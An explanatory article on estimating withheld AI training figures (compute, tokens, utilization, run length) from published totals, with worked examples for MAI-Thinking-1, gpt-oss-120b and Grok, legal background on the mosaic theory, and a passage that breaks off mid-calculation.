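# Reconstructing AI training recipes from published aggregate figures

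## The mosaic effect and the figures developers publish

Reconstructing an AI training recipe from published figures means using the few totals released about a model to work out the quantities and decisions the developer keeps private. Large language models are trained on thousands of chips that process trillions of words of text. Developers often release a number or two about the training run, such as the size of the model or the amount of text, and leave out the rest. Because these totals are related by arithmetic, an outsider can often compute a missing one. This is an example of what lawyers and intelligence officials call the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless pieces of information reveal something sensitive when combined.

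MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft released in June 2026, is a small example. The product page, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, lists 35 billion active parameters, the learned numbers used to process any one piece of text. In the technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) put the text used in the main stage of training at 30 trillion tokens, or word pieces. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by six, gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is roughly the computation that this stage required. Readers can therefore estimate the computation from the two published figures, even if a developer withholds that total.

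### The mosaic in secrecy law

The mosaic image comes from American court cases about intelligence records. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared gathering foreign intelligence to building a mosaic, in which an analyst fits together thousands of harmless-looking pieces to reveal the whole. The Supreme Court drew on that case in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Agencies have since used the argument mainly to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records.

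The Department of Justice's guide to that act distinguishes "compilation" from "mosaic". Compilation covers an agency's own unclassified items, which together may disclose something that none of them discloses alone. Mosaic covers the combination of government-held information with what is already public. The MAI-Thinking-1 calculation is an AI counterpart of compilation, because it combines a developer's own totals. A calculation that also uses a chip maker's data sheet or another company's downloadable model is a mosaic in the guide's sense.

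Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), President Obama's order on classified information, explicitly allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The Trump and Biden administrations kept the order.

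Specialists in classification had argued about this for decades. Quist, then a classification officer at Oak Ridge, held in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials should not classify a mere compilation. He started from what he called the keystone principle, that nobody can divide a secret into pieces that are all unclassified. If the assembled pieces show the secret, somebody misjudged at least one of them, and the remedy is to protect that piece. He could cite a Pentagon committee that in 1956 had called classifying compilations an attempt "to do the impossible", since an adversary can collect the public items too. The courts have not always agreed. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. The trial judge ordered their release, observing that different people could request the ratings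 one at a time, but the appeals court reversed him.

Quist also argued that because one unclassified item does no damage, any number of them does no damage either. This holds for unrelated facts but fails when the damage comes from how two facts relate to each other, a case Quist treated separately as "association". The product of a parameter count and a token count is an association of this type. His standard for the reader is more useful for judging a disclosure. He wrote that a classifier should assume that whoever receives the item is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with everything related that is already public.

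The main objection to the mosaic theory is that it can justify withholding anything. David Pozen made this objection in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article on the theory and the Freedom of Information Act, and summarised it that year in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. He said the reasoning has a "limitless character" because almost any fact might become dangerous when combined with another. An agency need not name the adversary or the missing fact, so the person requesting the record has nothing to rebut. His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the theory to close a whole class of deportation hearings without examining the risk in any single one. According to Just Security, the government has invoked the theory increasingly often since the September 2001 attacks. Jaffer (2010) notes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial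 as a factual claim about information, but that people usually use it to argue for some action.

Two of the cases concerned summary statistics, the closest legal parallel to an AI developer's aggregate figures. In *ACLU v. DOJ* (2004), a court accepted the FBI's explanation that innocuous-looking statistics would do harm when combined with facts already public. In *Gerstein v. DOJ*, a journalist requested totals for the FBI's use of search warrants that agents may execute without immediately notifying the target. The court did its own analysis, found the claimed harm unconvincing and ordered the totals released. Pozen knew of no other information request in which the mosaic theory had failed.

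A claim that a disclosure would expose a withheld training figure is easier to test than a claim about what spies could infer. The person making it can name the other figures needed, do the multiplication and state the margin of error. Someone who cannot do this is making the kind of claim that Pozen objected to.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The US government once tested how far capable outsiders could get with public information, though in nuclear weapons rather than AI. In the early 1960s officials worried about the "Nth country", the next unknown state to acquire nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive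 (2025), the physicists could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track.

The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took about three years and roughly three person-years of effort. The team chose plutonium implosion over the simpler uranium gun design, which they believed they could have finished much sooner, partly because implosion was the more interesting problem. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. Dobson and Selden learned whether they had succeeded only after their last briefing at Livermore, when the weapons designer James Frank told them that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the device,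 so the conclusion that it would have worked rests on the judgment of experts who knew the classified designs. Government reviewers have blacked out most of the supporting detail, including the list of what the team read.

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had one large advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: they knew a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, testifying in 1945 that the big secret was that the bomb went off. Similarly, competitors know from a released AI model that such a model can be built, and they can use a published training total to estimate roughly what training one takes.

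The experiment also had limits as a comparison. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it; these three ranked in the top quarter of American doctorates in the subject. He thought that moving knowledge and understanding from one country to another was much harder than moving blueprints. Design was also the cheap part of a weapon. The study assumed a reactor and processing plants to make 50 kilograms of plutonium, typically estimated at $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them. The team also had two decades of open literature explaining how shock waves, explosives and reactors work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that capable people with a rich public scientific literature can reach a credible design, but very weak evidence that they could do so from a handful of aggregate figures.

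### Parameters, tokens, operations, chips and stages

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few, so it has two parameter counts. The total count determines how much memory the model occupies, and the active count, the number of parameters used for each token, determines how much arithmetic that token requires. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters in total and 35 billion active. *MAI-1*, outside analyst Lockwood's notes on Microsoft's models, lists 512 experts, of which 8 are active.

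Training tokens are the word pieces processed in training, counting repeats. Their total is a poor guide to how much data a developer owns. A developer that goes through a trillion-token collection twice has trained on two trillion tokens. The total can also be smaller than the collection. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese-language notes on the Microsoft report by the blogger zrss, reports that the run went through its available web text only 0.55 times on average, leaving close to half of that text unused.

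The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs, and it is often confused with FLOP/s, the number performed per second. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, but it usually counts as two in chip specifications. An outsider who mixes the conventions will be wrong by a factor of two.

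Developers train AI models mostly on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processors (TPUs). Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format and is higher for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones. Developers sometimes report the number of chips and the length of the run, and sometimes only the product of the two, in chip-hours or chip-days.

The first stage of training, pre-training, adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. In Microsoft's case, this stage uses by far the most tokens. Mid-training continues with a smaller and more selective mixture, often in longer passages. In post-training, engineers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades the model's attempts and further training favours the better ones.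 Anyone using a published total needs to know which stages it covers, since some totals, such as Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens, cover only pre-training.

### The two accounting identities

Nearly every reconstruction rests on two equations for the same quantity. One counts the operations that the model needs:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies an incoming number by each active parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error. It takes two rounds of multiplying and adding, each as large as the forward pass, and so adds four operations per parameter. The first round finds the correction for the parameters in a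 layer, and the second carries the error back to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a widely used database of AI models, reaches the same figure by doubling the number of connections and then tripling the result, since the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. For mixture-of-experts models, the notes specify counting only the active experts. Using MAI-Thinking-1's trillion total parameters instead would inflate the compute estimate almost thirtyfold.

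The sign is ≈ because the factor of six omits some computation. The largest omission is usually attention, the step that compares each token with those before it, which takes more computation as passages get longer. Lockwood lists 78 layers and a width of about 6,650, and zrss reports pre-training on passages of 16,384 tokens. With those figures, ordinary attention in every layer would add roughly a quarter to the count. It would add much less if most layers compared only nearby tokens. The factor of six also causes a smaller overcount, because it includes the parameters in the model's vocabulary table, where looking up a token requires no arithmetic.

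The other equation starts from the machines:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The developer provides the number of chips and the training time, and the manufacturer's data sheet lists the peak speed once the number format is known. Utilization is the fraction of that peak used for operations the model needed. It is below 100% because chips spend much of a run waiting for memory or for each other. The equation is exact only because utilization accounts for every inefficiency, and developers often do not report it. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

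Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developer reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time. A V100 peaks at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit format, and a day has 86,400 seconds. An assumed utilization of 0.3 gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, while 0.5 would give 13.5 × 10²¹. The number format was also a guess, based on the company's size and the year, and such guesses can introduce more error than the one about utilization. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI puts the uncertainty from an unreported format and chip mode at a factor of four. Because of these uncertainties, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

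Both equations describe one run, so their right-hand sides must agree:

6 × active parameters × training tokens ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

An outsider who knows all the factors but one can calculate the last. Lockwood reports that MAI-Thinking-1's base model was trained on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. Dividing the pre-training compute by that number gives about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per chip, and dividing this result by the sustained speed per chip would give the length of the run.

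### Totals, derived figures and recipes

Published totals, derived figures and the training recipe are three different levels of knowledge. Published totals are the numbers the developer states, such as 35 billion, 30 trillion and 8,192. Derived figures are unpublished numbers calculated from published ones, so they carry the errors of their inputs and of any assumptions used in the calculation. Epoch AI attaches 90% intervals to the values in its database, ranging from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of about 31 for those it labels speculative. Its example of a speculative estimate is the one for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports of hardware and duration. The training recipe is the set of decisions needed to reproduce a model's quality at the same cost: the architecture, the data mixture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each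 adjustment to the parameters), the order of the stages, and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together.

Microsoft's 2026 release includes material at all three levels. The table lists the base model's stages as zrss reports them. The last column applies the counting rule with 35 billion active parameters and leaves out attention.

| Stage | Tokens | Passage length, in tokens | GB200 chips | Derived compute, in FLOP |
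|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 16,384 | 8,192 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Mid-training 1 | 3.4 trillion | 65,536 | 8,192 | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| Mid-training 2 | 150 billion | 262,144 | 4,096 | 3.2 × 10²² |

The sum is about 7.0 × 10²⁴, so an estimate based only on the headline 30 trillion tokens understates the base model's compute by roughly a tenth. Post-training adds further compute that these token counts do not cover. Microsoft's disclosures on its earlier MAI-1 allow a much less complete estimate. According to Lockwood's notes, MAI-1 trained on about 15,000 H100 chips, but without the length of the training run, readers can calculate only the maximum computing speed and not the total compute.

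Some of what Microsoft released is part of the training recipe. According to zrss, the target mixture for mid-training was 55% code, 35% science and mathematics and 10% background material, with no new synthetic source. No one could have calculated these choices from parameter and token counts. But an engineer who wanted to copy the run would still have to choose the web pages, licences and code, because the technical report's summary describes the pre-training data only broadly, as public and licensed human-generated material that includes web pages and public GitHub code.

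The architecture figures show the same gap. Lockwood lists 78 layers, 512 experts, a model width of 6,652 and an expert width of 10,240. A block connecting N inputs to M outputs has N × M parameters. If every layer had 512 experts, each with one such block going in and one coming out, the experts alone would have 5.4 trillion parameters, more than five times the published total. Lockwood also lists a "down projection" of 3,072, which may mean that the model compresses each token before an expert processes it. Using 3,072 instead of 6,652 gives 2.5 trillion, which is still far too many. Perhaps only some layers have experts, or one of the entries means something else. The model width may also be a typo for 6,656, which is exactly half the 13,312 that Lockwood gives for the full feed-forward layer.

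## Deriving a withheld number from the published ones

Headline totals, like Lockwood's layer figures, may not measure what their labels suggest. An outsider has to establish what each total counts before putting two of them into an equation.

### Putting the figures on one basis

Confusing active and total parameters can cause the largest error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion total parameters and 5.13 billion active parameters for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, so using the wrong count changes every result by a factor of 23. Developers may also count active parameters differently. OpenAI includes the table that turns the model's final output into a choice of token, but leaves out the equally large table that looks up each incoming token. Each table holds 0.58 billion parameters, so a developer that counted both would report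 5.71 billion active parameters, 11% more.

Confusing tokens collected with tokens processed is usually a smaller mistake. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a mathematics model with 1.04 billion parameters. Their finished collection holds about 346 billion tokens, but the main run used only 236 billion of them. Someone who mistook the collection for the training total would overstate the compute by nearly half. The paper also reports that the run took about 450,000 steps and processed 524,000 tokens (the batch size) between parameter updates. Multiplying these figures gives about 236 billion, so a reader could have calculated the token total even if the paper had omitted it.

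Prignano and colleagues report that training their model took 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, including pre-training, distillation (here, training on millions of worked solutions) and fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning. Pre-training alone took 6 × 1.04 billion parameters × 236 billion tokens, or 1.47 × 10²¹ FLOP. The remaining 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP corresponds to about 38 billion tokens of distillation and fine-tuning. This estimate is sensitive to the parameter count. The model has about 0.80 billion parameters outside its lookup tables, and if the total had been calculated with that number, the same subtraction would give 120 billion tokens.

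The paper's chart comparing the model with its rivals counts different training stages for different models, according to the paper's appendix. For one rival, VibeThinker 3B, the chart counts a single stage. For another, MiniCPM5 2B, it counts one trillion tokens of mid-training but not the earlier pre-training.

A developer can avoid this confusion by listing the stages separately. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) does so for a model trained on Nvidia H200 chips. Its table totals about 53,200 chip-hours, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The largest stage, continued pre-training on 974 billion tokens, took about 25,100 chip-hours, and fine-tuning took about 17,200. An outsider who had only the total and the token count would attribute more than twice the actual hours to that stage of pre-training. The entry for training on very long passages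 needs separate treatment because it includes all the time allocated on the cluster, including startup and recovery from failures.

Company-wide figures need a larger correction, because most research computing goes to experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The spending totals for Z.ai and MiniMax came from their filings for stock-market listings. Treating a year of research spending as the cost of training the released models would overstate that cost by a factor of four to ten.

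In an earlier paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller correction, assuming that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Their estimate covers the development of individual models such as GPT-3, whereas Denain and Wu's totals include basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than operations. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than a final run does, so the final run's share of the operations is probably higher than its share of the spending.

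### Counting the unknowns

The two accounting identities link seven quantities: compute, active parameters, tokens, number of chips, time, peak speed and utilization. With two equations, five known values usually determine the other two, unless those two appear only multiplied together. For example, if a developer withholds both active parameters and tokens, the compute determines their product but not either value. The machine equation contains neither quantity, so it can only check the compute.

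There are 21 ways to withhold two of the seven quantities. In 14 of them an outsider can recover both, and in the other seven an outsider can recover only their product.

| Withheld | What the other figures determine |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Tokens, with one equation left over as a check |
| Compute and tokens | Both |
| Tokens and utilization | Both |
| Compute, tokens and utilization | Tokens divided by utilization |
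| Active parameters and tokens | Their product |
| Chips and time | Their product, in chip-hours |

The fourth row is common in practice, because developers often publish neither the compute nor the utilization. Rearranging the equation that joins the two identities gives

tokens ÷ utilization ≈ chips × time × peak speed ÷ (6 × active parameters)

If everything on the right side of the equation is public, each possible utilization corresponds to exactly one token count. A developer may withhold both numbers, but if an engineer later mentions the utilization in a talk, or an employee mentions the size of the dataset, anyone can calculate the other.

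If a developer publishes chip-hours, the seven quantities become six, since chip-hours replace two of them. Peak speed is also hard to withhold once the developer has named the chip, since usually only two or three number formats are plausible.

### Working through gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published the active parameters of gpt-oss-120b and stated that its training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. For the data, the model card gives only "trillions of tokens". Its account of pre-training mentions neither utilization nor number format. Compute, tokens and utilization are therefore unknown, and the ratio of tokens to utilization follows in three steps, if the run used a 16-bit format:

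1. 2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 7.56 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.
2. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit format, so the chips could have performed at most 7.48 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Each token requires 6 × 5.13 billion = 3.08 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Dividing gives 243 trillion tokens at 100% utilization, or 2.43 trillion for each percentage point.

At 20 to 40% utilization, the compute is 1.5 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the token count, including repeats, is 49 to 97 trillion.

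This is an upper range because it assigns every hour to pre-training. The 2.1 million hours appear in the card's pre-training section, which suggests that they cover only that stage, but the sentence refers to "the training run". OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using methods similar to those for its earlier o3 model, and did not report those hours separately. If the total includes them, the estimate of pre-training tokens falls in proportion. For example, if half the hours went to reinforcement learning, the range would be 24 to 49 trillion tokens.

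Reinforcement learning also performs fewer operations per chip-hour, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix uses 1 to 10% for the latter. An estimate of total compute therefore needs a separate utilization for each stage, and a token estimate should count only the pre-training hours.

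The estimate would be higher if OpenAI pre-trained in an 8-bit format, because an H100 can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The same hours and utilization would then give 97 to 194 trillion tokens. The real increase would probably be less than double, because utilization usually falls when the arithmetic speeds up but the memory and network do not. OpenAI used a 4-bit format for the experts' parameters in post-training, but that does not show which format it used in pre-training.

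A public test of the same architecture gives a much lower speed. NVIDIA's documentation page *GPT OSS 120B* records a 16-bit pre-training run on 64 H100s, which the company last verified in August 2026. Each chip processed 1,966 tokens per second and performed 58.4 × 10¹² operations per second, about 6% of its peak. The factor-of-six rule gives 60.5 × 10¹² operations per second for that token rate, within 4% of the recorded value, so the rule works well for this model. At NVIDIA's speed, 2.1 million chip-hours would process about 15 trillion tokens.

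OpenAI's software was probably faster, since the company used specially optimised code, while NVIDIA's run was a short test that ended with the model still predicting text poorly. But the test shows that 20% is not a safe minimum for a model that uses so few of its parameters at once.

The table shows results for the 2.1 million hours at several utilizations, including Epoch AI's usual 30–50%, and assumes a 16-bit format. Denain and Wu chose a lower range because the Chinese companies they studied used H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips.

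| Utilization | Compute if all hours were pre-training, in FLOP | Tokens if all hours were pre-training | Tokens if half were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (NVIDIA's test) | 4.4 × 10²³ | 15 trillion | 7 trillion |
| 15% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 36 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 49 trillion | 24 trillion |
| 30% | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 73 trillion | 36 trillion |
| 40% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 97 trillion | 49 trillion |
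| 50% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 121 trillion | 61 trillion |

An outsider can also start from a plausible token count and calculate the utilization. If OpenAI used 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, its utilization was about 12%, or twice that if half the hours went to reinforcement learning. The published figures are therefore compatible with either an ordinary dataset processed at low utilization or a very large one processed at high utilization.

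### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Outsiders have had to estimate the training compute of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, from public remarks. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk saying that pre-training had finished "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Grok 3 would have used about 3 × 10²⁶.

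The machine equation provides a rough check. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI used its Colossus cluster, which had about 100,000 H100s. Together, these chips have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit format. At 40% utilization, the whole cluster would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 30 days and reach the total in roughly three months. It would take 117 days at 30% utilization and 70 days at 50%.

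Such run lengths are plausible, but they only weakly support the compute estimate because they were calculated from it. Reliable start and end dates would allow a proper test. Any error in the Grok 2 figure also carries over into the estimate. "10X" is a round number from a public announcement, and xAI may not have used all the chips for the whole run.

Epoch AI estimated that training the later Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It based this on known details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up, and warned that xAI's statements were often vague. On another page, Epoch AI gives the training compute as approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider can check these two estimates against each other. H100s can perform at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit format in 246 million H100-hours, so the compute estimate implies 57% utilization.

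That utilization is above Epoch AI's typical range, and a run that included much reinforcement learning should fall below the range. If reinforcement learning took as many chip-hours as pre-training, at a third of the utilization, the hours would double but the compute would rise by only a third, so the average utilization would be two-thirds of the pre-training value. An 8-bit run would explain the numbers, because the implied utilization is only about 29% when measured against the 8-bit peak. The two estimates may instead rest on different assumptions. Either way, an outsider who converts the hours at the usual 16-bit speed and 40% utilization gets 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30% below the published compute.

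### Energy in place of chip-hours

A published energy total can stand in for chip-hours, because each chip draws a fairly predictable amount of power. An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts. The servers around it need more for processors, memory and networking, and the building needs more again for cooling and power conversion. The data-centre industry calls the ratio of the building's total consumption to that of its computing equipment power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The conversion is

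chip-hours ≈ energy ÷ (power per chip × average load × server overhead × PUE)

In its database notes, Epoch AI uses a server overhead of 1.82 and, for 2025, a PUE of 1.08. The overhead comes from a standard Nvidia server that draws 10.2 kilowatts with eight H100s. At full load, the power per chip is 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.08, or 1.38 kilowatts. One gigawatt-hour (GWh) is therefore enough for about 730,000 chip-hours, which is at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ 16-bit FLOP, or 7.8 × 10²³ at 30% utilization.

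For Grok 4, Epoch AI used an overhead of 2.03 and a PUE of 1.2. It also assumed that chips in training draw three-quarters of their maximum power on average. The database formula leaves out this factor because it calculates peak power. Cottier and colleagues included average load when they calculated the cost of electricity for training, but estimated it because manufacturers' specifications did not give it. The next table shows how much these choices matter.

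| Overheads | Average load | Power per H100 | Chip-hours per GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database notes (1.82 and 1.08) | 100% | 1.38 kW | 727,000 |
| Database notes (1.82 and 1.08) | 75% | 1.03 kW | 969,000 |
| Grok 4 estimate (2.03 and 1.2) | 100% | 1.71 kW | 586,000 |
| Grok 4 estimate (2.03 and 1.2) | 75% | 1.28 kW | 782,000 |

As Epoch AI applies them, the two methods (first and last rows) give results that differ by less than 8%, because the higher overheads nearly cancel the lower load. Mixing assumptions from the two widens the range to a factor of about 1.65. An outsider also needs to know where the developer measured the energy, because no overheads apply to a total for the chips alone and PUE doesn't apply to a total for the servers.

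These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about utilization. Suppose OpenAI had withheld the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b and published an energy total of 2.7 GWh, the figure from the last row. Outsiders would have estimated between 1.6 and 2.6 million chip-hours, depending on which row they used, so publishing energy instead of hours would have hidden very little.

Epoch AI's energy total of 310 GWh for Grok 4 cannot confirm the 246 million chip-hours because Epoch AI calculated it from them. The water and emissions estimates come from the energy total, so a reader can use them to undo its rounding. Epoch AI multiplied the energy by 0.49 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to get 154,000 tons, and dividing back gives 314 GWh. The water estimate of 754 million litres also gives 314 GWh. Rounding a sensitive total offers little protection if the developer also publishes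 a more precise figure derived from it.

Electrical capacity can replace the number of chips in the same way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these into the computing power of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100s. The power per H100-equivalent fell from 1.9 kilowatts to 1.6 and then 1.1 because newer chips do more computing per watt. Using 1.38 kilowatts for every year would overstate the 2023 fleet by about 40% and understate the 2025 fleet by almost 20%. The totals cover everything OpenAI ran, so they give only an upper limit on the size of any single training run.

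### How errors combine

Since every step is a multiplication or a division, an error in one input carries through in proportion. A utilization that is 30% too high makes the compute and the token count 30% too high. When several inputs are uncertain, combining all the low values and then all the high ones gives the widest range.

Epoch AI provides low and high inputs for estimating the cost of a large OpenAI run: 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, 90 and 165 days, and $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. It intends these as 10th and 90th percentiles. Multiplying the low values gives 86 million chip-hours and a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives 396 million chip-hours and $1.19 billion. The cost varies by a factor of nine, although no input varies by more than a factor of 2.5.

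If the errors are independent, it is unlikely that all of them point in the same direction. Statisticians then combine the uncertainties on a logarithmic scale. For inputs that may each be wrong by a factor k in either direction,

combined factor = exp √((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …)

Here the three factors are 1.58 for the chips, 1.35 for the duration and 1.41 for the price, and the combined factor is 1.91. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate of about $390 million by 1.91 gives a range of roughly $205 million to $750 million.

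Because the formula squares each term, the largest uncertainty dominates. For gpt-oss-120b, a utilization range of 20 to 40% creates an uncertainty of a factor of 1.41 in either direction, whereas rounding the hours to 2.1 million introduces an error of at most 2.4%, which barely changes the combined factor. OpenAI could have rounded to 2 million hours without making the token estimate much less certain, but publishing the utilization would have narrowed the estimate considerably.

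The independence assumption fails when several estimates share an input. In each of 50,000 simulated calculations, Denain and Wu drew one utilization and one chip price and applied them to all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market or the period. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low values cancel, making the total look more certain than it was.

Shared errors can also help an outsider, because they cancel in a ratio. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b needed "almost 10x fewer" chip-hours than gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model has 3.61 billion active parameters and the larger has 5.13 billion. If both runs had the same utilization, number format and share of reinforcement learning, the smaller model processed about one-seventh as many tokens (0.1 × 5.13 ÷ 3.61 = 0.14). This ratio is much more certain than either token count, although the smaller model may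 have run at a different utilization.

Uncertainty about the number format needs different treatment because the possibilities are separate cases. OpenAI might have done most of its arithmetic in a 16-bit or an 8-bit format, but probably not in anything between, so averaging the two peak speeds would describe a run that is unlikely to have happened. It is better to calculate a range for each format and look for evidence that rules one out.

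## Working out hardware utilization and the length of the run

The token estimate for gpt-oss-120b depended on an assumed utilization because OpenAI published neither the token count nor the utilization. Microsoft has released enough for outsiders to calculate utilization for the run that produced MAI-Base-1, the base model of MAI-Thinking-1, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has done the same for DeepSeek-V3. Both results depend on which operations, hours and peak speed the calculation uses.

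### What the percentage includes

For a single chip,

utilization = operations per token × tokens per second ÷ peak speed

To calculate utilization for its own runs, Microsoft AI counts the operations in matrix multiplications and attention, and ignores lighter steps such as normalization. It measures time over a whole training step, including data loading, communication between chips and the parameter update. It then divides the resulting rate per chip by 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Nvidia's 16-bit figure for one GB200.

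The choice of peak speed can halve or double the result. Like an H100, a GB200 has an 8-bit peak twice its 16-bit peak. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros. Training normally uses dense arithmetic, and Microsoft specifies the dense figure.

Microsoft calculates utilization against the 16-bit peak, even though MAI-Base-1 did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit. The forward pass and the step that carries errors back through the layers mostly used 8-bit multiplications, while the step that corrects the parameters used 16-bit ones. About four of the six operations per parameter were therefore 8-bit. At full speed, a chip running that mixture would reach about 3.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 20% utilization by Microsoft's definition is only 13 or 14% of the chip's peak for the formats used. An outsider who considers only all-16-bit and all-8-bit runs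 would miss this case.

Utilization figures also differ in whether they count recomputation. Chips often lack the memory to keep every intermediate result of the forward pass until the backward pass needs it, so engineers discard some results and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. Model FLOP utilization excludes these repeated operations. Some engineers instead report hardware FLOP utilization, which includes them and can be up to a third higher.

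Published percentages also usually describe the hours when training was running normally. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal language models, is typical: *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median utilization of 20.3 to 20.7% on H100s for its smaller model, after filtering out the time spent saving checkpoints and running validation tests. Goodput measures the lost time. Microsoft defines it as the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration. Together the two percentages give the length of a run:

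run length = compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization × goodput)

### MAI-Base-1

Microsoft reports 90.0% goodput and 51 hours of overhead for the pre-training of MAI-Base-1. If the overhead accounts for the remaining 10%, the run lasted 510 hours, or just over 21 days, of which 459 hours were productive. Because both published figures are rounded, the run could have lasted anywhere from about 502 to 518 hours.

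The overhead figures contain a small inconsistency. Microsoft attributes 18 hours (35% of the overhead) to slow running, 14 hours (27%) to periods with no training steps, and 6.5 hours (15%) to repeating steps after a return to an earlier checkpoint. The first two percentages match a total of 51 hours, but 6.5 hours is only 13% of 51. The 15% is probably the mistake, since a total small enough to make it correct would contradict the other two percentages.

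With 34.7 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens and 8,192 chips, the calculation has four steps:

1. 8,192 chips × 459 hours × 3,600 = 1.35 × 10¹⁰ productive chip-seconds.
2. 30 trillion tokens ÷ 1.35 × 10¹⁰ = about 2,200 tokens per chip per second.
3. Each token needs 6 × 34.7 billion = 2.08 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so each chip sustained 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
4. Dividing by the peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ gives 18.5%.

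Microsoft reports approximately 20%. Attention, which the factor of six omits, accounts for the gap. In 65 of the model's 78 layers, a token looks back over a window of only 512 tokens. In the other 13 it can look back over the entire passage of up to 16,384 tokens, or about 8,192 on average. Attention in each layer handles 10,240 numbers per token (80 attention heads with 128 numbers each). For each earlier token, training performs 12 operations per number: two to compare the tokens, two to mix in the result, and twice as many again in the backward pass. The additional work per token is

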